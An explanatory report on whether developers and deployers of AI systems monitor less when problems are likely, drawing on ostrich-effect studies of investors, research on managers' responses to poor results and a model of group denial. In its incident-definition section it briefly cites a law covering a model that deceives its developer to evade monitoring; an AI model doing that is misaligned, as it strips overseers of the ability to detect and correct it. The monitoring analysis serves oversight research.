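# Does monitoring of deployed AI systems slacken when problems are likely?

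## What would it mean for monitoring to slacken when problems are likely?

Monitoring an AI system means collecting and examining information about how it behaves once people are using it. Companies test AI systems under controlled conditions before release, but a system that passes can still go wrong with real customers, odd inputs or uses that nobody planned for. Developers and deployers are the organisations best placed to notice these problems. A developer builds the model or system, and a deployer puts it to use, often after buying it from someone else. If a hospital answers patients with a chatbot built on another firm's language model, the hospital is a deployer and the firm that trained the model is a developer. A company that runs its own chatbot is both.

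Monitoring takes effort, so companies have to decide how much of it to do and when. People often avoid information they expect to be unpleasant. Investors, for instance, check their accounts less after markets fall. If companies treat their AI systems the same way, they monitor less when problems are more likely, and so keep poorer records of the weeks that matter most. To test whether this happens, we first need to define what would count as slackening.

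*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It defines monitoring broadly as "any type of measurement", from continuous tracking to plain data collection, provided that the system is already in at least partial use and that the measurement concerns the system itself or the parts that interact with it directly. By that definition, a company that stores every conversation and reads none of them is monitoring, though it isn't finding anything out. The quantity to watch is therefore the review rate, which is the share of records, alerts or periods that a person or an automated reviewer examines. Monitoring is state-dependent when the review rate changes with how likely problems are.

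An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions and shows that laws and databases differ on whether near misses count as incidents. The OECD and the EU's AI Act require actual harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, also includes events that nearly caused harm. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, mostly requires harm but makes an exception for a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Near misses give early warning, so a company that doesn't record them will learn of some dangers only after they cause harm.

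### Where scrutiny can drop

Monitoring has four steps: recording, reviewing, escalating and reporting. A company can do less of any one of them without changing the others.

Recording means saving the system's inputs, outputs, version and actions. A company records less if it keeps logs for less time or never installs a monitor that it knows it needs. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) separates failures that an available monitor would have caught, had it been installed, from failures that no available signal could have shown. Of the 36 verifiable public incidents in the paper's collection, 19 raised no alert. The sample is small and can't show why monitors were missing or unable to detect the failures, but it is a reason not to assume that every missing alert reflects a decision not to look.

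Most monitoring happens during review, which Sidhu and colleagues say is usually done in layers. Fast automated classifiers screen inputs and outputs, slower ones examine whatever the fast ones flagged, periodic checks run over the stored logs, and people sort the resulting alerts into real problems and false alarms. Review slackens when a team samples fewer conversations, raises the threshold for an alert or lets the review queue grow. Monitoring still needs people as well as automation. In one study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

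Escalating means passing a finding to someone with the authority to act on it. One participant in the NIST workshops found it unclear what the plan was after a monitor detected an anomaly. Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety frameworks of eleven AI developers and found that about half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents, though internal practice may well be more complete than the published documents. Without such a process, a worrying alert can go no further because the engineer who sees it has no designated person to tell.

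Reporting means informing people outside the company, such as a regulator, customers or the public. A company can fail to do this even if it reviews diligently and escalates promptly. The workshop participants complained of a "lack of incentives to report incidents", according to Rao and colleagues.

Monitoring can slacken even if nobody switches off the logs. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, a review of research in economics and psychology, point out that besides refusing to look, people can pay no attention to information they have, or interpret it charitably. A monitoring team might interpret an alert charitably by marking it as a false alarm too readily.

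Small lapses at each step also compound. Suppose that in an ordinary week each of the four steps passes on 80% of the incidents that reach it. Then about 41% of incidents (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) end in a report. If each step passes on 60% in a bad week, only about 13% of incidents do. A drop of a quarter at each step thus cuts the chance that outsiders learn of an incident by about two thirds.

### Suspicion, confirmation and exposure

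"Looking away" from a problem means something quite different depending on whether the problem is privately suspected, confirmed or public. Suppose an insurer uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions. On Monday complaints are up and the support team suspects something is wrong with the chatbot, but nobody has read the transcripts. On Tuesday an engineer reads two hundred of them and finds that the chatbot has been inventing a refund policy. A month later a newspaper prints the story.

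The ostrich effect is the tendency to look less when preliminary signs suggest bad news. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, explain it by assuming that definite knowledge of a loss hurts more than a suspicion of it. A person with discouraging preliminary news may therefore put off getting the rest, even when it is free. They had investors in mind, but they mention other applications, such as a business executive who must decide whether to investigate warning signs about a deal.

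By Tuesday evening there is no longer anything to avoid finding out, at least about the refund policy. The insurer can fix the fault, disclose it or hide it. Hiding it would be worse than avoidance in most people's eyes, and it is a different act, since one can only conceal what one already knows. After the newspaper story, outsiders do much of the looking whether the insurer likes it or not. Evidence that a company kept quiet about a known fault, or that it investigated energetically once the press had called, therefore doesn't settle what it did when it merely had a suspicion. (Confirming one fault can also create fresh suspicions. The insurer now has reason to wonder about the other chatbot, the one that handles claims, and it may prefer not to check.)

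The public evidence is overwhelmingly about how failures are exposed. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2020 to 2026. Internal monitoring detected 24 of them, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and legal proceedings revealed the rest. Faults that engineers find and repair quickly seldom reach a public database, and Mumtaz and colleagues warn that such cases are probably under-represented. The 5% therefore describes only failures that became public. It doesn't show how many failures companies caught privately, or whether they monitored more closely at some times than at others.

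### Looking away, complacency and alarm

Suppose somebody did obtain a company's review rate, week by week, and found that it moved. Three patterns would be worth telling apart.

If the company avoids bad news, the review rate falls after warning signs appear. If it grows complacent, the rate falls during a long run of good results, when there are no warning signs. If it reacts with alarm, the rate rises after bad news.

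The model of Karlsson and colleagues predicts that people will sometimes look away from bad news and sometimes look harder at it than at good news. Looking at once makes bad news hurt more than waiting would, but it also lets people get used to the loss sooner. People look away when the extra hurt outweighs the benefit of adjusting sooner, and look harder when the benefit is greater. Individuals may differ in how they respond. In *The Ostrich Effect*, Loewenstein, Seppi and colleagues sorted individual investors into "ostriches" and their opposites. Two teams inside one company could differ as well, and the company's average review rate might then stay flat while one team reviewed less and the other reviewed more.

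Avoidance and complacency are easy to confuse because both leave the start of a bad period unexamined, but they differ in timing. A complacent company is already checking less when problems begin, and can be expected to check more once bad news arrives. An avoidant company checks steadily through the quiet months and stops when complaints come in.

A review rate can also fall for an innocent reason, such as overload. If a team can examine 100 alerts a week, and a bad week brings 1,000 instead of the usual 100, the review rate drops from 100% to 10% even though everybody is working as hard as before. Golman and colleagues call something active avoidance only if the person knows the information is available, and either has free access to it or would avoid it even if access were free. The overloaded team knows about the alerts but would read them all if reading took no time, so it doesn't meet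 the second condition. In practice, overload and avoidance are harder to tell apart, because a team could use its workload as an excuse. Golman and colleagues note that people can cite the expense of a medical test to justify, even to themselves, refusing it for other reasons.

### A hundred weeks

A simple example shows how much state-dependent monitoring can distort an incident record. Three firms run identical AI systems for 100 weeks. Each system causes one incident a week in 80 quiet weeks and ten a week in 20 bad weeks, so each firm has 280 incidents in total. Each firm reviews 50 of the weeks and finds every incident that happened in them. The firms differ only in which weeks they review.

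| Firm | Quiet weeks reviewed | Bad weeks reviewed | Incidents found | How much worse bad weeks look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 + 100 = 140 | 10 times |
| Avoidant | 48 of 80 (60%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 48 + 20 = 68 | 1.7 times |
| Alarmed | 32 of 80 (40%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 32 + 180 = 212 | 22.5 times |

The avoidant firm illustrates the last column. It has 48 incidents on file for 80 quiet weeks, or 0.6 a week, and 20 incidents for 20 bad weeks, or 1 a week. Anyone who reads its file will conclude that bad weeks have about 1.7 times as many incidents as quiet ones, when they have ten times as many. In general, the apparent ratio is the true ratio multiplied by the review rate in bad weeks and divided by the review rate in quiet weeks, which here is 10 × 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.7.

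All three firms could truthfully tell a regulator that they review half of all weeks. The even-handed firm finds half of the incidents everywhere, so its comparisons are accurate and doubling its count gives the true total of 280. Doubling the avoidant firm's count gives 136, less than half the true total. The alarmed firm's record looks worst because it found the most incidents, 212 against the avoidant firm's 68, from the same system. A low incident count may mean that a system is safe or that nobody was looking at the right time, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

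State-dependent monitoring also distorts trends. If the even-handed firm became avoidant between one 100-week period and the next, its recorded incidents would fall from 140 to 68, and its board might conclude that the system had improved when it had not changed. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that stable biases cancel out when one compares two periods, assuming the method of measurement stays fixed. State-dependent monitoring violates that assumption.

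The avoidant firm can correct its error if it has kept a list of the weeks it reviewed. Dividing its twenty incidents by the two reviewed weeks gives ten a week, which is correct. In practice the correction would be less reliable, because bad weeks vary and two of them make a poor sample, especially if the firm picked the two that looked least alarming.

More use also brings more incidents, even when a system is getting safer. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that conversations in which people in the United States sought support from chatbots about self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so their share fell from 60% to a third. These figures are rough, since they extend OpenAI's data to every other chatbot, but they illustrate why a rising incident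 count is as ambiguous as a low one.

### What data would test it

Incident counts alone cannot test the hypothesis. A test must compare the company's review rate over time with how likely problems were, using a measure of likelihood that does not depend on when the company chose to look.

Self-driving cars come closest to offering the independent measure. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and the distance driven each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on the media. From January 2019 to February 2025, the correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Shifting one series by up to six months in either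 direction produced no significant match. The companies reported at least one collision in every month of that period, but the database had no incidents in 54% of the months.

That clearly shows how little can be inferred from an empty month. It doesn't test the ostrich hypothesis, because the attention of the press varied, not that of the companies. The collision reports also aren't wholly independent, since the companies file them, though under threat of penalties.

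With the right data the test itself would be straightforward. For each week, let *r* be the review rate, *s* the strength of the warning signs that the company had in hand the week before, *q* the number of weeks since it last confirmed a problem, and *w* the number of alerts waiting for review. One would then estimate

*r* = *a* + *bs* + *cq* + *dw*.

Looking away predicts a negative *b*, meaning that stronger warnings bring less review, while alarm predicts a positive *b*. Complacency predicts a negative *c*, because checking declines as the quiet spell lengthens. If *b* appears negative but shrinks to zero when *w* is added to the equation, overload is the likely cause.

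The warning signs have to be ones that the company could see at the time, since people can't avoid looking for a fault they don't suspect. User complaints would qualify, but they also add to the workload, which makes avoidance hard to distinguish from overload. A better signal would be news that the same model had failed at another deployer, which suggests that problems are more likely without adding alerts to review. An auditor could later read the same share of each week's stored logs, chosen at random, including logs from weeks that nobody reviewed. This would give an estimate of how many incidents occurred, provided the company had recorded at a steady rate.

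Companies hold most of this material, and participants in the NIST workshops remarked that much of the relevant information is proprietary. Outsiders usually get the incident count without the review rate. Researchers studying investors have had both kinds of data, because a fund can count how often its clients log in and market performance is public.

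## Do investors look away when they expect bad news?

On average they do, but logins to investment accounts drop by only about a tenth after the market falls. Logins rise again after severe falls, and one group of very active investors checked their accounts more when the market fell than when it was flat.

### From treasury bills to login counts

The term "ostrich effect" comes from research on savings in Israel. Galai and Sade (2006), in *The "Ostrich Effect" and the Relationship between the Liquidity and the Yields*, found that government treasury bills paid more than bank deposits that were equally risky but harder to cash in. Savers normally accept a lower return for the freedom to sell, so the deposits should have paid more. Taxes, risk and transaction costs didn't explain the gap, which widened in uncertain times. Galai and Sade suggested that the explanation was information. Treasury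 bills have a market price that moves and deposits don't, and savers seemed willing to accept a lower return to avoid seeing those movements.

An investor who pays to avoid news about their holdings is uninformed in good months and bad months alike. Karlsson and colleagues narrowed the term "ostrich effect" to looking away after bad early signs. Only in this narrower sense does avoidance depend on whether the news is likely to be bad, and counts of how often investors log in to their accounts can test for it.

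### Why a suspicion might hurt less than knowledge

Karlsson and colleagues' model has two dates. On the first, an investor hears how the market did, perhaps on the evening news. This preliminary news, *p*, is her best guess about how her own portfolio did, but her shares may have done better or worse than the market. She can log in and learn the exact figure now, or wait for the second date, when she will learn it anyway.

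In the model, if an investor looks now, her reaction to the preliminary news is stronger by a factor of 1 + *α*, but she adjusts at once and feels nothing more from that news later. If she doesn't look, she adjusts only partly, and a fraction *θ* of the preliminary news still affects her at the second date.

Suppose that her feelings are simply proportional to gains and losses. Looking gives her (1 + *α*)*p* now and nothing later, while not looking gives her *p* now and, on average, *θp* later. The advantage of looking is therefore

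(1 + *α*)*p* − (*p* + *θp*) = (*α* − *θ*)*p*.

If *α* is larger than *θ*, this is positive after good news and negative after bad news. Suppose *α* = 0.5 and *θ* = 0.2, and the news suggests that she has lost £1,000. Looking hurts as much as losing £1,500. Not looking hurts as much as losing £1,000 now and £200 later, so she doesn't log in. If the news suggests a £1,000 gain, looking is as pleasant as gaining £1,500 and not looking is as pleasant as gaining £1,200, so she logs in. If she kept worrying about unseen losses, with *θ* = 0.8, not looking after the bad news would hurt as much as losing £1,800, and she would rather look.

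The assumption that knowing about a loss hurts more than suspecting one is plausible. An investor who sees the market fall can still hope that her own shares escaped, and Karlsson and colleagues cite psychological research in which vague knowledge was less vivid and easier to interpret hopefully. She reads the market news correctly, without deceiving herself, and chooses only when to find out how her own shares did.

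Information can also be useful to an investor who might want to trade. The model includes this benefit of looking, so it predicts fewer logins after bad news, but not zero.

The authors tested the prediction on daily login totals from the Swedish state pension system and from Vanguard, an American investment company. When the stock index was 1% higher relative to its average over the previous four days, logins were about 1% higher in Sweden and 5 to 6% higher at Vanguard. The Swedish result was statistically weak in one of the two main analyses. Login totals also don't show who stopped looking or whether they had anything in common.

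### A million retirement accounts

*Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015) followed individual investors through Vanguard's daily records for 2007 and 2008, which covered 1,168,309 people with workplace retirement accounts. The study concentrated on a random 100,000 who received no quarterly statements by post, because logins give a fuller record of how often those people checked their accounts. The median investor logged in on 36 days in two years and traded on one day.

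Logins were 9.5% lower on the day after the Dow Jones index fell. Falls earlier in the week and month lowered them further. Adding up the estimates for all three periods, an investor who had seen the market fall over each of them was about 15% less likely to log in than one who had seen no falls. A lack of press coverage doesn't explain this, because the estimates allow for the number of front-page stories about the market. (Each extra story raised logins by about 4%.)

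Investors also logged in less when traders expected the stock market to be volatile. A ten-point rise in the VIX, an index of that expected volatility, went with 4% fewer logins. One might have expected more logins, since information is usually worth more when things are uncertain.

Weekends provide a cleaner test because markets are closed and prices can't change between Saturday and Sunday. Some investors still log in on both days, and across 92 weekends, more people did this after a good week for the market. They probably logged in again on Sunday for the pleasure of seeing their portfolio's value again.

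The pattern reversed among people who held no shares. Of the investors in the main sample whose logins clearly responded to the market, 79% were ostriches, who logged in less when it fell, and 21% did the opposite. Among accounts without shares, the proportions were 33% and 67%. Sicherman and colleagues suggest that bond prices may have risen as shares crashed, or that bondholders enjoyed comparing themselves with people who had lost money. Either way, a falling stock market mostly deterred people from looking when it was bad news for them.

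The 79% figure calls for caution because only about 14% of the accounts showed a clear response in either direction. Among all accounts, however faint the response, 54% leaned towards looking away and 43% towards looking more. Still, investors who looked away in 2007 tended to do so again in 2008, so the pattern isn't all noise.

Investors logged in more after the market fell by more than about 3% in a day than after a day with no change. Such falls were rare and happened mostly in the crash of late 2008. Even investors who usually avoided looking after a fall logged in more. In the model's terms, the value of being able to act may have grown enough to outweigh the pain of looking. But most of those who logged in didn't trade, so curiosity could also explain the increase.

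### Looking at what one already knows

An investor who doesn't check her account after a bad day could be avoiding news, or she could already know what she has lost and not want to look at it. Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these motives in *Attention Utility*. They define attention utility as the pleasure or pain of paying attention to something, apart from what one learns from it.

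The field data came from Barclays Stockbroking, a British online broker, and covered April 2012 to March 2016. The analysis used 69,100 accounts whose owners had bought a share and then made no other trade for several days. Owners were 3.7 percentage points more likely to log in if the new share had risen the day before, a relative increase of about 8%. Part of this difference reflected the wider market, the investor's other holdings and the size of the price move. After accounting for these, owners were still 1.5 percentage points more likely to log in after a gain than after a loss.

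Investors who logged in on one day of a market closure were about 5% more likely to log in again the next day if their new share had gained before the closure. Investors who know only roughly how a share has done might log in for the details, but that can't explain the second login, because these investors had already seen the figure and the market was still closed.

The authors then ran three experiments. In the first, they emailed 1,780 British investors a summary of how their most valuable share had performed over six months, and offered £1 for completing a survey about it. The email had already given everyone the news, so the survey could only make them think about it. About 31% of those whose share had risen took part, compared with 26% of those whose share had fallen.

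In the second experiment, some randomly chosen investors were offered £2 instead of £1. The extra pound raised participation by 2.9 percentage points, while having a winning share raised it by 4.6. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues conclude that a winning share motivates people more than doubling the pay does. The estimates are too imprecise to show which effect is larger, but it is striking that they are comparable.

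The third experiment used American investors and withheld the exact figures from some of them until the survey. This should have raised participation if people wanted the information, but it made no detectable difference. The evidence is limited, though, because anyone can look up a share price and so had little need of the survey. Whether the share had gained or lost money made no significant difference either, but having a share that had beaten the American stock index raised participation by 7.4 points. Investors may mind evidence that they chose badly more than they mind losing money.

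Participants in these experiments were not randomly assigned winning or losing shares, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But six-month returns are so erratic that skill or temperament probably had little effect on who held a winning share.

Investors were also less likely to trade their *other* shares on days after the new share had fallen, and this difference almost disappeared once logins were taken into account. A broker's website lists all of an investor's holdings together, so people who stayed away to avoid seeing the new share didn't see their other shares either.

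People show the same reluctance with everyday money. Olafsson and Pagel (2018), in *The Ostrich in Us*, studied an Icelandic service that gathers a person's bank accounts in one place. People logged in more when their income arrived and when they had more cash, and less when they had more consumer debt. Logins also increased when a balance went from negative to positive. A payday login may only be a check that the wages have arrived. The effect of debt is more troubling, since people in debt have good reason to watch their accounts.

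### The investors who looked more

In *The Meerkat Effect*, Gherzi, Egan and colleagues (2014) set out to link the ostrich effect to personality but didn't find the effect they expected. Their 617 investors, all clients of Barclays Wealth Management, logged in more both when the market rose and when it fell. The authors compared them to meerkats, which put their heads up whenever something happens. The more neurotic investors increased their logins more than others did in falling markets, though one might have expected them to look away.

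The conflict with the American results is smaller than the two animal names suggest. The last three rows of the table use each study's estimates to compare a market change of a given size with no change.

| | Sicherman and colleagues | Gherzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | 100,000 Americans saving for retirement | 617 active British investors |
| Period | 2007–2008 | 2004–2009 |
| How often they logged in | About 12% of all days | 37% of trading days |
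| Market change measured | The day before the login | The day of the login |
| Logins with a 1% rise | 2.5% higher | 6% higher |
| Logins with a 1% fall | 4% lower | 2% higher |
| Logins with a 5% fall | 3.5% higher | 12% higher |

In both groups, logins increased with the size of a fall, and at a similar rate. But the Americans' logins dropped by about 6% as soon as the market was down at all, and only a large fall offset that drop. Gherzi and colleagues' statistical model has no term for such a drop, so it could not have detected one. The investors they studied also responded much more strongly to gains than to losses. Duane Seppi, who co-wrote the original ostrich paper, suggested to them that a general alertness to market movements might be hiding an ostrich effect. Gherzi and colleagues accept that this is possible but think substantial differences remain.

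Trading explains some of the rest. When the authors excluded logins that led to a trade, a 1% fall raised logins by less than half a percent. When they also averaged returns over five days, losses reduced logins. But after both good and bad Fridays, logins rose over the weekend, when nobody could trade, so investors who checked after losses weren't only logging in to trade.

The samples differed as well. People saving for a distant retirement can safely ignore a bad week, and Gherzi and colleagues suggest that active investors prefer to get bad news over with. The investors in their study came from a Barclays survey about attitudes to financial markets, which 617 of the 19,251 invited clients completed. The survey ran from September 2008 to December 2009, during and after the crash. The experiments described above suggest that people with losing shares are less willing to answer questions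 about them, so the survey may have missed many of the investors who avoid bad news.

Nationality can't explain the difference, because Barclays Stockbroking customers were also British and chose their own shares, and they looked more when the market and their shares were up. They logged in on about 20% of days, less often than the investors in the meerkat study. People who check often may avoid bad news less, but with so few studies this is a guess.

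### Is looking simply less useful after a fall?

All of this could have a simpler explanation. Logging in takes a little time and has no practical use for somebody who doesn't plan to trade. If fewer people plan to trade after the market falls, fewer will log in, even if they aren't avoiding bad news.

This explanation fits some of the evidence. Large market movements in either direction should make trading more attractive, and both the American savers and the investors in the meerkat study logged in more at those times. But it doesn't explain why logins fall on ordinary bad days. Sicherman and colleagues found that logins dropped by 9.5% after the market fell, while the number of trades didn't drop significantly. Most of the people who stayed away wouldn't have traded anyway.

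Planning Monday's trades does not explain the repeat weekend logins either, because the pattern remained when Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues excluded every market closure immediately before a trade. The Icelandic data also count against this explanation. The World Economic Forum's *What is the 'ostrich effect' and how does it affect your personal finances?* (2018) explains that people used that service to check their accounts, not to move money. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues add that users could have avoided substantial penalty payments by checking more often.

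Another version of the argument is that investors avoid looking to protect themselves from their own bad decisions. Someone who knows that she panics and sells at the bottom may be wise not to look. Sicherman and colleagues found that ostriches did trade less in falling markets, and they think this may benefit some of them. But people also avoided bad news on Sundays, when they couldn't sell, and in a survey that paid £1 and involved no trading. These cases are few and the effects are small, but the usefulness of information doesn't explain them, while a dislike of looking at bad news does.

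### What carries over to a company

A company running an AI system is in a similar position to the investor on the first date. It receives warning signs, such as a few more complaints than usual, without looking for them, and has to decide whether to find out more. If companies behaved like investors, they would review their systems less often when the signs were mildly bad and more often again when something went badly wrong. Researchers who studied only major failures would then see plenty of scrutiny and miss the avoidance. A team that avoided one unpleasant chart might also miss everything else on the same dashboard, as the stockbroker's customers did.

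The investor's position differs from a company's in other ways. Her loss has already happened, and the market won't fall further because she isn't watching. A faulty chatbot keeps giving bad answers until somebody notices, so a company has much more to gain from looking. But the investor in the model eventually learns the truth whatever she does, while a company may never learn of a harm that its users don't report, and a review it puts off may never happen.

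An investor also checks a portfolio alone. In a company, the engineer who reads an AI system's logs may have no stake in what they contain, and it is her job to read them. If she doesn't, a colleague can. This should make people less likely to avoid the logs, unless the person who decides how much gets read is the one whose project would look bad if problems were found.

Finally, the investor is looking at her own money and owes nobody an explanation. If she looks away, she bears most of the consequences herself, whereas a company that looks away may harm users who had no say in the decision. What a company learns can also oblige it to act or to tell others, which gives it a motive for ignorance that the investor doesn't have. These studies can't show the net effect of such motives, because none of them observed anyone who was looking on behalf of an organisation.

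## Do managers look away from bad results?

Some managers look away from bad results in experiments, but the evidence from managers at work is indirect. Studies of companies mostly record what firms do after poor results, such as spending more on research or changing strategy. They don't show how closely anyone examined the results first.

### Two opposed predictions

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March argued that managers judge results against a target. When results fall short, managers look for the cause and a fix, which Cyert and March called problemistic search, and they stop looking once results beat the target. On this view, a company would examine its chatbot more closely once complaints rose above the level it considers normal, and would grow complacent while they stayed below it.

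The organisation researchers Jordan and Audia predicted in 2012 that managers would sometimes respond to poor results by changing the standard they judge them by, which protects their self-image, instead of searching for a solution. A manager whose product missed its accuracy target might point to its growing number of users, or compare it with a worse product. A manager who then considers the result acceptable has no reason to search for a solution.

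Both predictions concern managers who have already seen a disappointing figure, whereas the ostrich effect concerns people who avoid getting the figure. But changing the standard for judging the figure can still reduce monitoring. A manager who decides that 300 complaints a week is normal for a growing product won't ask anyone to read the transcripts.

### What companies do after poor results

On average, firms respond to bad results in the direction Cyert and March predicted. *Unfinished business* (2023), a meta-analysis, combined 205 studies covering about 3.4 million firm-years. The further firms fell below their performance targets, the more they tended to search for solutions, take risks, change strategy or spend on research and development. But the correlation was only −0.076, so the size of the shortfall explains about 0.6% of the variation in what firms did. Many firms could have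 ignored their bad results without changing the average much.

Two other reviews also found mixed results. Verver, van Zelst and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship*, analysed 259 estimates from 154 studies and found stronger evidence that firms search for solutions after poor results than that they make changes. *Organizational responses to performance feedback* (2021), a review of 113 studies, describes findings that vary and often conflict. All three reviews draw on the same field of research, so they don't independently confirm one another.

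Missing a goal may also change where firms search. Keil, Syrigos and colleagues (2023) found that global drug companies that missed their primary goal searched further from what they already knew (*(In)consistent performance feedback and the locus of search*).

*Unfinished business* suggests that experience makes executives overconfident and so less responsive to a shortfall. The correlation was −0.059 in studies that took account of the chief executive's time or experience in the job, and −0.110 in studies that didn't. This is weak support, because it compares groups of studies rather than experienced executives with new ones. A similar comparison for bonuses, share options and other performance incentives found no significant difference in how firms responded below target.

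A bigger difficulty is that we can't tell from a firm's response whether its managers looked into the problem. A firm that spends more on research after a bad year may have studied its failures carefully, or it may have started a new project to avoid thinking about the old one. The bad results in this literature are also typically accounting figures such as profits, which a company has to calculate every year, whereas nobody has to read a chatbot's transcripts.

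### How managers treat the figures they have

Hansen and Nielsen (2022), in *How Do Public Managers Learn from Performance Information?*, ran two experiments with managers in public education. In the first, they changed the order of the questions so that some managers thought about performance before answering the rest. In the second, they gave managers either a high or a low performance signal. Low performance made managers focus more on the problem and favour immediate changes to improve performance, but it didn't make them more likely to say they would search for innovative solutions.

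This partly matches what Cyert and March predicted. The managers didn't dismiss the bad result, but they wanted to act on it more than to explore it. Hansen and Nielsen gave the managers the result, so the experiments can't show whether the managers would have looked it up themselves.

There is also some evidence that people change the yardstick. In *Self-Assessment, Self-Enhancement, and the Choice of Comparison Organizations for Evaluating Organizational Performance*, Audia, Brion and Greve (2015) asked participants to choose firms for comparison. Participants focused on protecting their self-image were more likely than those focused on judging accurately to choose weaker and less similar firms. IESE Insight, a business school publication, illustrates this with a car company's chief executive who compares the company with makers of household appliances.

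Managers can also remember bad results as better than they were. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied working managers who repeatedly competed for rewards and learned each time how they had done relative to the others. The managers remembered their past performance as better than it had been and overestimated how well they would do in future. The two errors tended to occur in the same people. Because the managers were told their results, the study doesn't show whether they would have avoided bad news. But it suggests that regular reports to managers aren't enough unless someone makes them reread the old ones.

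Arshad's *Self-serving Incentives of Managers* reports the experiment that comes closest to testing whether managers look away. Managers had to evaluate employees and could first collect information about them. Some managers were paid less if they gave a high evaluation. They collected less information than managers who had nothing to lose, and raised employees' pay by less even when they had collected everything available. Arshad presented the work in January 2021 under the title *Managers' Self-Serving Incentives*.

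The managers in this experiment avoided evidence that somebody else had done well, because it would cost them money. A manager who avoids evidence of a faulty product may also be trying to avoid a cost, but embarrassment and responsibility affect that decision too. Arshad compared managers with different incentives, and didn't test whether the same manager looked less as results got worse.

Arshad also found that managers avoided less information when employees proposed their own evaluations and the managers saw these afterwards. Managers may find it harder to stay ignorant when someone with the opposite interest will describe the same facts.

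### How denial spreads through a group

Managers seldom face bad results alone, and their colleagues' reactions can change their best response. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) models mathematically how this happens.

The members of a group work on a joint project, and each decides whether to continue or stop. Each member's eventual gain or loss depends partly on her own decision and partly on everyone else's. Before they decide, they all see the same warning. Each can accept it, or deny it by ignoring it, forgetting it or explaining it away. While they wait for the outcome, hope makes them feel better and dread makes them feel worse. Denying the warning lets a member stay hopeful, but it leads her to make a bad decision.

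Suppose a team is about to launch a product. If everyone carries on, each member gains 10 points from a good product or loses 10 from a faulty one. A fifth of that gain or loss comes from her own decision and the rest from her colleagues'. Carrying on also takes effort, which subtracts 1 point. Hope adds a quarter of whatever a member expects to gain, and dread subtracts a quarter of whatever she expects to lose. At the start, everyone thinks there is an 80% chance that the product is good. Then a test finds that it is faulty.

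If a member's colleagues all accept the result and stop, she gets 0 by accepting it too. If she denies it and carries on alone, she loses 1 point to effort and 2 through her own decision, but gains 2.5 from hope, a quarter of the 10 points she expects. Her total is then −0.5, so she is better off accepting the result.

If her colleagues all deny the result, she loses 8 points through their decisions whatever she does. If she accepts the result, she also dreads that loss, which takes away another 2 points and leaves her with −10. If she denies it, she eventually loses the full 10 points and 1 more through the effort of denial, but she can be hopeful in the meantime. Her hope is weaker than before, because she always denies bad news and so knows that her optimism isn't evidence of a good result. She uses the original odds instead and expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. Her hope is worth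 a quarter of that, or 1.5 points, so she ends up with −9.5, which is better than −10.

| | Colleagues face the facts | Colleagues deny them |
|---|---|---|
| She faces the facts | 0 | −10 |
| She denies them | −0.5 | −9.5 |

The same people with the same test result can therefore settle into either realism or denial and stay there, though everyone ends up 9.5 points worse off in denial. Someone who worked alone and bore the whole loss would get −8.5 from denial and 0 from facing the facts, so she would never choose denial.

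In the model, denial spreads because colleagues who ignore the warning make the future worse, and a worse future is harder to face. It does not spread through imitation, because everyone has seen the same warning, so colleagues' behaviour provides no further information, and the model includes no pressure to conform.

Let *q* be the initial chance of good news, *H* and *L* the value of the project after good and bad news, and *α* the share of the outcome that depends on a member's own decision. Both patterns are possible if

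(1 − *q*)(*H* − *L*) < (1 − *α*)(−*L*)

and if hope and dread matter enough but not too much. The left side represents the temptation to deny bad news even if colleagues' behaviour is fixed, and the right side is the harm that their denial does. In the example, the left side is 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the right side is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The weight on hope and dread, which was a quarter, must lie between about 0.21 and 0.30. With less weight everyone faces the facts, and with more weight everyone denies them.

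The effect reverses when colleagues' denial benefits an employee. Bénabou gives the example of bank employees who issue ordinary mortgages during a mild recession. The loans earn less than in a boom but are still worthwhile for the bank, so each employee benefits if her colleagues remain optimistic and keep working. Their denial makes the bad news less bad and easier for her to accept, so she is less likely to deny it herself. If their decisions didn't affect her, their denial would make no difference to hers.

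Bosses usually affect their staff more than their staff affect them. In the model, denial and realism therefore spread from leaders to their subordinates. An engineer might lose interest in warning signs because her manager has, even if the manager never tells her to ignore them.

Very bad news can shock a group out of denial because it makes a wrong decision more harmful. But it also increases the damage that colleagues in denial will do. If members' fates are closely tied, this second effect can outweigh the first and push a realistic group into denial. Investors looked at their accounts again after severe market falls, but Bénabou's model implies that a close-knit company might not respond the same way.

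According to Bénabou, the groups most at risk are those that work on new and complex technologies that are usually profitable but have a small chance of disaster, or those whose members can't easily leave. An AI company whose employees hold much of their wealth in its shares would fit both descriptions.

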